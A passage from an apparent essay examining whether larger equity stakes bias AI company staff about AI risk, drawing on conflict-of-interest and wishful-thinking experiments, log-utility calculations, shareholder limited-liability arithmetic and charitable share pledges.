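*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) came closer to testing that. The study recruited 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. The auditors read five difficult accounting cases and decided whether the company's accounts followed the rules. Half imagined working for the company and half for an outside investor. The company group approved 29% of the accounts and the investor group approved 21%, although no money depended on their answers.

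A second experiment varied the form of pay. The researchers put 112 people into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an agent for each, to negotiate the sale of a fictional company. They paid the agents in one of three ways:

- a fixed fee of $9
- $3 plus 50 cents for each $1 million by which the price moved in their client's favour
- $3 plus up to $10 of "future business", if the client chose to give it

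After advising their clients, the agents privately estimated what the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of an expert panel's valuation of $14 million, so they had a reason to be honest. On average, the sellers' agents still valued the company at $17.6 million and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

The form of pay made no significant difference to these private estimates. Even agents on a fixed fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, gave estimates biased towards their own client. Agents also underestimated this bias. Buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but the estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' value.

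This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that bias grows steadily with money. The 56 agents were divided among three kinds of pay and two sides, which left only about nine in each group, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The amounts were also tiny. A seller's agent on performance pay earned $10 at a price of $14 million, and a 10% fall in the price would have cost that agent 70 cents.

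Moore and colleagues suggest that money may have had little effect because it is such an obvious motive. Someone who argues a client's case for money can explain their behaviour by the money and doesn't need to believe the argument, while someone who argues it out of loyalty lacks that explanation and may come to believe it. If that is right, AI staff who have defended their company for years may be biased whether or not they own shares, and Altman's tiny stake in OpenAI doesn't make him neutral. This explanation would also fit the mortgage managers who bought houses during the bubble, since their private beliefs seem to have matched their work.

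### Wishful thinking about losses

Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) varied the amount of money much more in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. In one experiment, 221 people briefly saw a striped pattern and said whether it tilted left or right. A tilt in one direction meant a one-in-three chance of losing money, whatever they answered. They could earn a bonus for a correct answer, so they had a financial reason to report what they saw.

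People in one experiment were about 17 percentage points less accurate at identifying a pattern when it signalled a possible loss, which suggests that they partly saw what they hoped to see. Raising the loss from 10 pence to £5 made people report more anxiety but increased this wishful thinking by only 2.7 points, which was not statistically significant. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 10 pence to £8 didn't reduce it, and neither did a 200-fold increase in another experiment, from 5 pence to £10.

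Before seeing the data, we might expect people to fool themselves more when the truth is more unpleasant and less when mistakes are expensive. Engelmann and colleagues wrote this idea as a formula:

wishful thinking = 2 × σ × q × Z ÷ (M + 2λ)

Here σ is how prone someone is to anxiety, q is the chance of the loss if the bad pattern appears, Z is how painful the loss would be, M is the prize for accuracy, and λ is how hard it is to fool oneself, which increases as the evidence gets clearer. Wishful thinking should therefore rise in proportion to Z and fall as M rises, but neither happened to a measurable extent.

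The clarity of the evidence did matter, as the formula predicts. In a version that used mild electric shocks instead of losses, wishful thinking was about 8 points for the hardest patterns and about 2.5 points for the others. Engelmann and colleagues proposed a revised model in which people can deceive themselves without penalty up to a limit, which depends on how ambiguous the evidence is, but cannot go beyond it. Under this model, a $30 billion stake wouldn't distort someone's reading of a clear test result any more than a $1 million stake would, but either could distort their reading of an unclear one. Much of the evidence about the dangers of future AI systems is unclear.

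Better evidence also explains the one case in which larger bonuses helped. In a task that asked whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, people could count the dots, and those who sometimes did showed less wishful thinking when the bonus was high. Paying for accuracy seems to work if people can use extra effort to find out more.

A fifth experiment, with 600 people, offered the same expected earnings in two ways. Some started with £16 and lost 50 pence each time a bad pattern appeared, while others started with nothing and gained 50 pence each time a good one did. Those facing losses showed about 14 points of wishful thinking, while those who stood to gain were slightly pessimistic. An Anthropic employee who has seen the shares reach $126 may therefore react more strongly to a possible fall to $100 than one still waiting for a first grant to gain value, though an employee's situation is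 very different from the experiment.

These results have an important limitation for comparing AI fortunes, because the 10 pence and the £5 were each a fifth of what the participant started with. If people react to the share of their money at risk rather than the amount, the experiment did not vary what matters. The stakes were also small, with a largest loss of £5.

### What another million dollars is worth

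There is a good reason why the share might matter more than the amount. An extra $1 million changes the life of someone with $100,000 much more than the life of a billionaire. Economists often represent this by treating wellbeing as the logarithm of wealth, so that each doubling of wealth adds the same amount:

loss of wellbeing = ln(wealth before ÷ wealth after)

The examples below are invented, apart from the size of the founder's stake.

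| Person and event | Wealth before | Wealth after | Loss of wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with $1 million, all in shares, after a 10% fall | $1 million | $900,000 | 0.11 |
| Founder with $30 billion, all in shares, after a 10% fall | $30 billion | $27 billion | 0.11 |
| Early employee who resigns and loses $5 million of unvested equity | $10 million | $5 million | 0.69 |
| New recruit who resigns and loses $1 million of unvested equity | $1.1 million | $100,000 | 2.40 |

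On this measure, the founder and the employee lose the same amount of wellbeing from a 10% fall, although the founder loses 30,000 times as many dollars. The new recruit loses more wellbeing by resigning than the early employee, despite losing a fifth as much money. Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked about 85% of his family's wealth when he left OpenAI, faced a loss of 1.9 on this measure. The founder would have to lose $25.5 billion to lose as much wellbeing.

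If wellbeing levels off faster than the logarithm, very rich holders have even less at stake than ordinary staff. But people also want money for status, control of a company or the means to change the world, and those who do may never feel they have enough. Someone who plans to give a fortune away may also value the last billion nearly as much as the first, since there are always more good causes to fund.

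Selling some shares should make it easier to speak out, because a person with cash can afford to lose a job. An employee with $10 million of stock and no savings could be left with nothing if the company failed, while one who had sold $2 million of it would be comfortable either way. But savings may not make that person candid, as Edward Horrigan's testimony to Congress suggests.

Cash also makes a failure of the company less frightening, which weakens one reason for a shareholder to be careful.

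### Harm that shareholders don't bear

AI shareholders could answer that a bigger stake should make them more careful, because a catastrophe would wipe out their shares and might also kill them.

As with the banks, though, shareholders can't lose more than their shares, however much harm the company does to others. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion. Releasing a model early would add $50 billion to its value, but might cause an accident that bankrupts the company and does $10 trillion of damage to everyone else. If p is the chance of the accident, the shareholders gain on average as long as:

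(1 − p) × $50 billion > p × $1 trillion

Shareholders gain from the release on balance if the chance that it causes damage is below about 4.8%. Counting the damage to everyone else, the release is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 0.45%. Between those two figures, the release benefits shareholders but does the world more harm than good.

The size of a person's holding doesn't affect either threshold. At a 1% chance of an accident, the shareholders as a group gain $39.5 billion on average, so someone with $10 million of stock gains $395,000 and someone with $10 billion gains $395 million. Both would prefer to release the model. Real people dislike the risk of ruin, so they would probably refuse at a lower chance than 4.8%. But the highest chance they would accept rises as they sell shares, because the cash would survive the company's collapse. If wellbeing follows the logarithm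 of wealth, someone with $9.5 million in shares and $500,000 in cash would accept a chance of up to about 1.5%, and someone with $5 million of each would accept up to about 3.4%.

Fear for one's own life restrains people less than it might seem, because each decision usually changes the risk only slightly. Under the assumptions used earlier, a nine-month delay would lower Anthropic's share price by about 10%, which would cost the median employee about $1.5 million. Suppose the delay also reduced the chance that AI kills everyone by one in 10,000. US regulators value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so the reduction in the employee's own risk is worth about $1,300. If employees would pay ten times as much for safety because they are rich, the reduction would be worth about $13,000.

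On these numbers, the delay is a bad deal for anyone who considers only their own interests and has more than about $130,000 of stock, a tenth of which is $13,000. Nearly all of Anthropic's staff have far more stock than that, so self-interest favors the same choice whether they have $1 million or $30 billion.

But the same delay would save about 800,000 lives on average, because the risk applies to eight billion people. The employee would give up less than $2 per life saved, which very few people would knowingly refuse to do. An employee who cares even a little about others would support the delay if they believed it would reduce the risk.

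Money is therefore more likely to influence people by changing what they believe about the delay. Nobody can measure a change of one in 10,000 in the risk from a technology that doesn't exist yet, so an employee could sincerely conclude that a delay would achieve nothing. They might be right, since a pause by one company could let a less careful rival take the lead. But it is hard to tell whether such an argument is sound or just convenient, and shareholders have a financial reason to find it persuasive.

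### Shares pledged to charity

Many Anthropic staff have promised to give away some of their shares. This would remove their conflict of interest if they stopped caring about the shares once they had given them away, but people usually donate to causes they care about. We can represent this by counting the charity's shares at a reduced weight:

interest in the share price = own shares + w × charity's shares

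Here w is how much the donor values a dollar for the charity compared with a dollar of their own. If w is 0.5, the donor would be equally happy to get $1 themselves or have $2 go to the charity.

In the earlier example of Anthropic's three-for-one match, an early employee with 100,000 shares kept 50,000 and the charities received 200,000. If the donor values each of the charities' shares at w times one of their own, their interest in the share price changes from 100,000 shares to the equivalent of 50,000 + 200,000w, which is an increase if w is more than 0.25. For a later recruit who gives a quarter of their shares and receives a one-for-one match, it is an increase if w is more than 0.5.

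The gift is worth making at these same values. An early employee gives up one share so that the charity gets four, which makes sense only if the employee values a charity's dollar at least a quarter as much as their own. So if people donate purely because they value the cause, the donation never reduces their interest in the share price, and usually increases it. At $126 a share, a 10% fall would have cost the early employee $1.26 million before the gift. Afterwards, it would cost the employee $630,000 and the charity $2.5 million.

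The calculation leaves out other reasons to give, such as tax relief, approval from colleagues or a wish to reduce the conflict. A donor with those motives may care little about what the charity's shares are worth. The result also depends heavily on the match. Without one, a founder who gave away 80% of their shares would have a smaller interest in the price unless they valued the charity's money as much as their own.

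Once a charity sells donated shares, the donor no longer has an interest in their price on the charity's behalf. A pledge that the donor hasn't yet carried out doesn't reduce the donor's stake, because the donor still owns the shares.

A charitable interest is also harder to notice than a selfish one. An employee who wants a bigger house knows that the wish has nothing to do with whether a model is safe, but one whose shares will pay for AI safety research can argue, perhaps correctly, that a high share price makes the world safer. If Moore and colleagues are right that people resist bias better when the motive is plainly money, employees who pledge their shares could believe more sincerely in whatever biased judgments they still make.

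### A direct test on AI staff

Studies of doctors and laboratory volunteers are imperfect evidence about people who build AI models. A direct test would compare AI employees' equity with their estimates of AI risk. But a simple comparison would mislead, because people who worry less about AI may be more willing to join early, stay longer and keep their shares.

Researchers could get around some of these problems because share prices have risen so quickly. Anthropic's options had an exercise price of $2.38 in June 2025 and $17.66 in February 2026. If two engineers joined in those months, did the same job and received options on the same dollar value of stock, the earlier hire's gain would now be more than seven times the later hire's, mostly by luck. Researchers could anonymously ask early and late hires how likely they think a catastrophe is, and compare their answers with what they said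 when they were hired.

If bias grows with money, worry should have fallen more among the June 2025 recruits than among the February 2026 recruits. If bias levels off early, the two groups should have changed by about the same amount, and only a comparison with people who hold no equity would show any effect. The researchers would need data on individual holdings, which only the company has, and staff would have to trust that their employer couldn't trace their answers.
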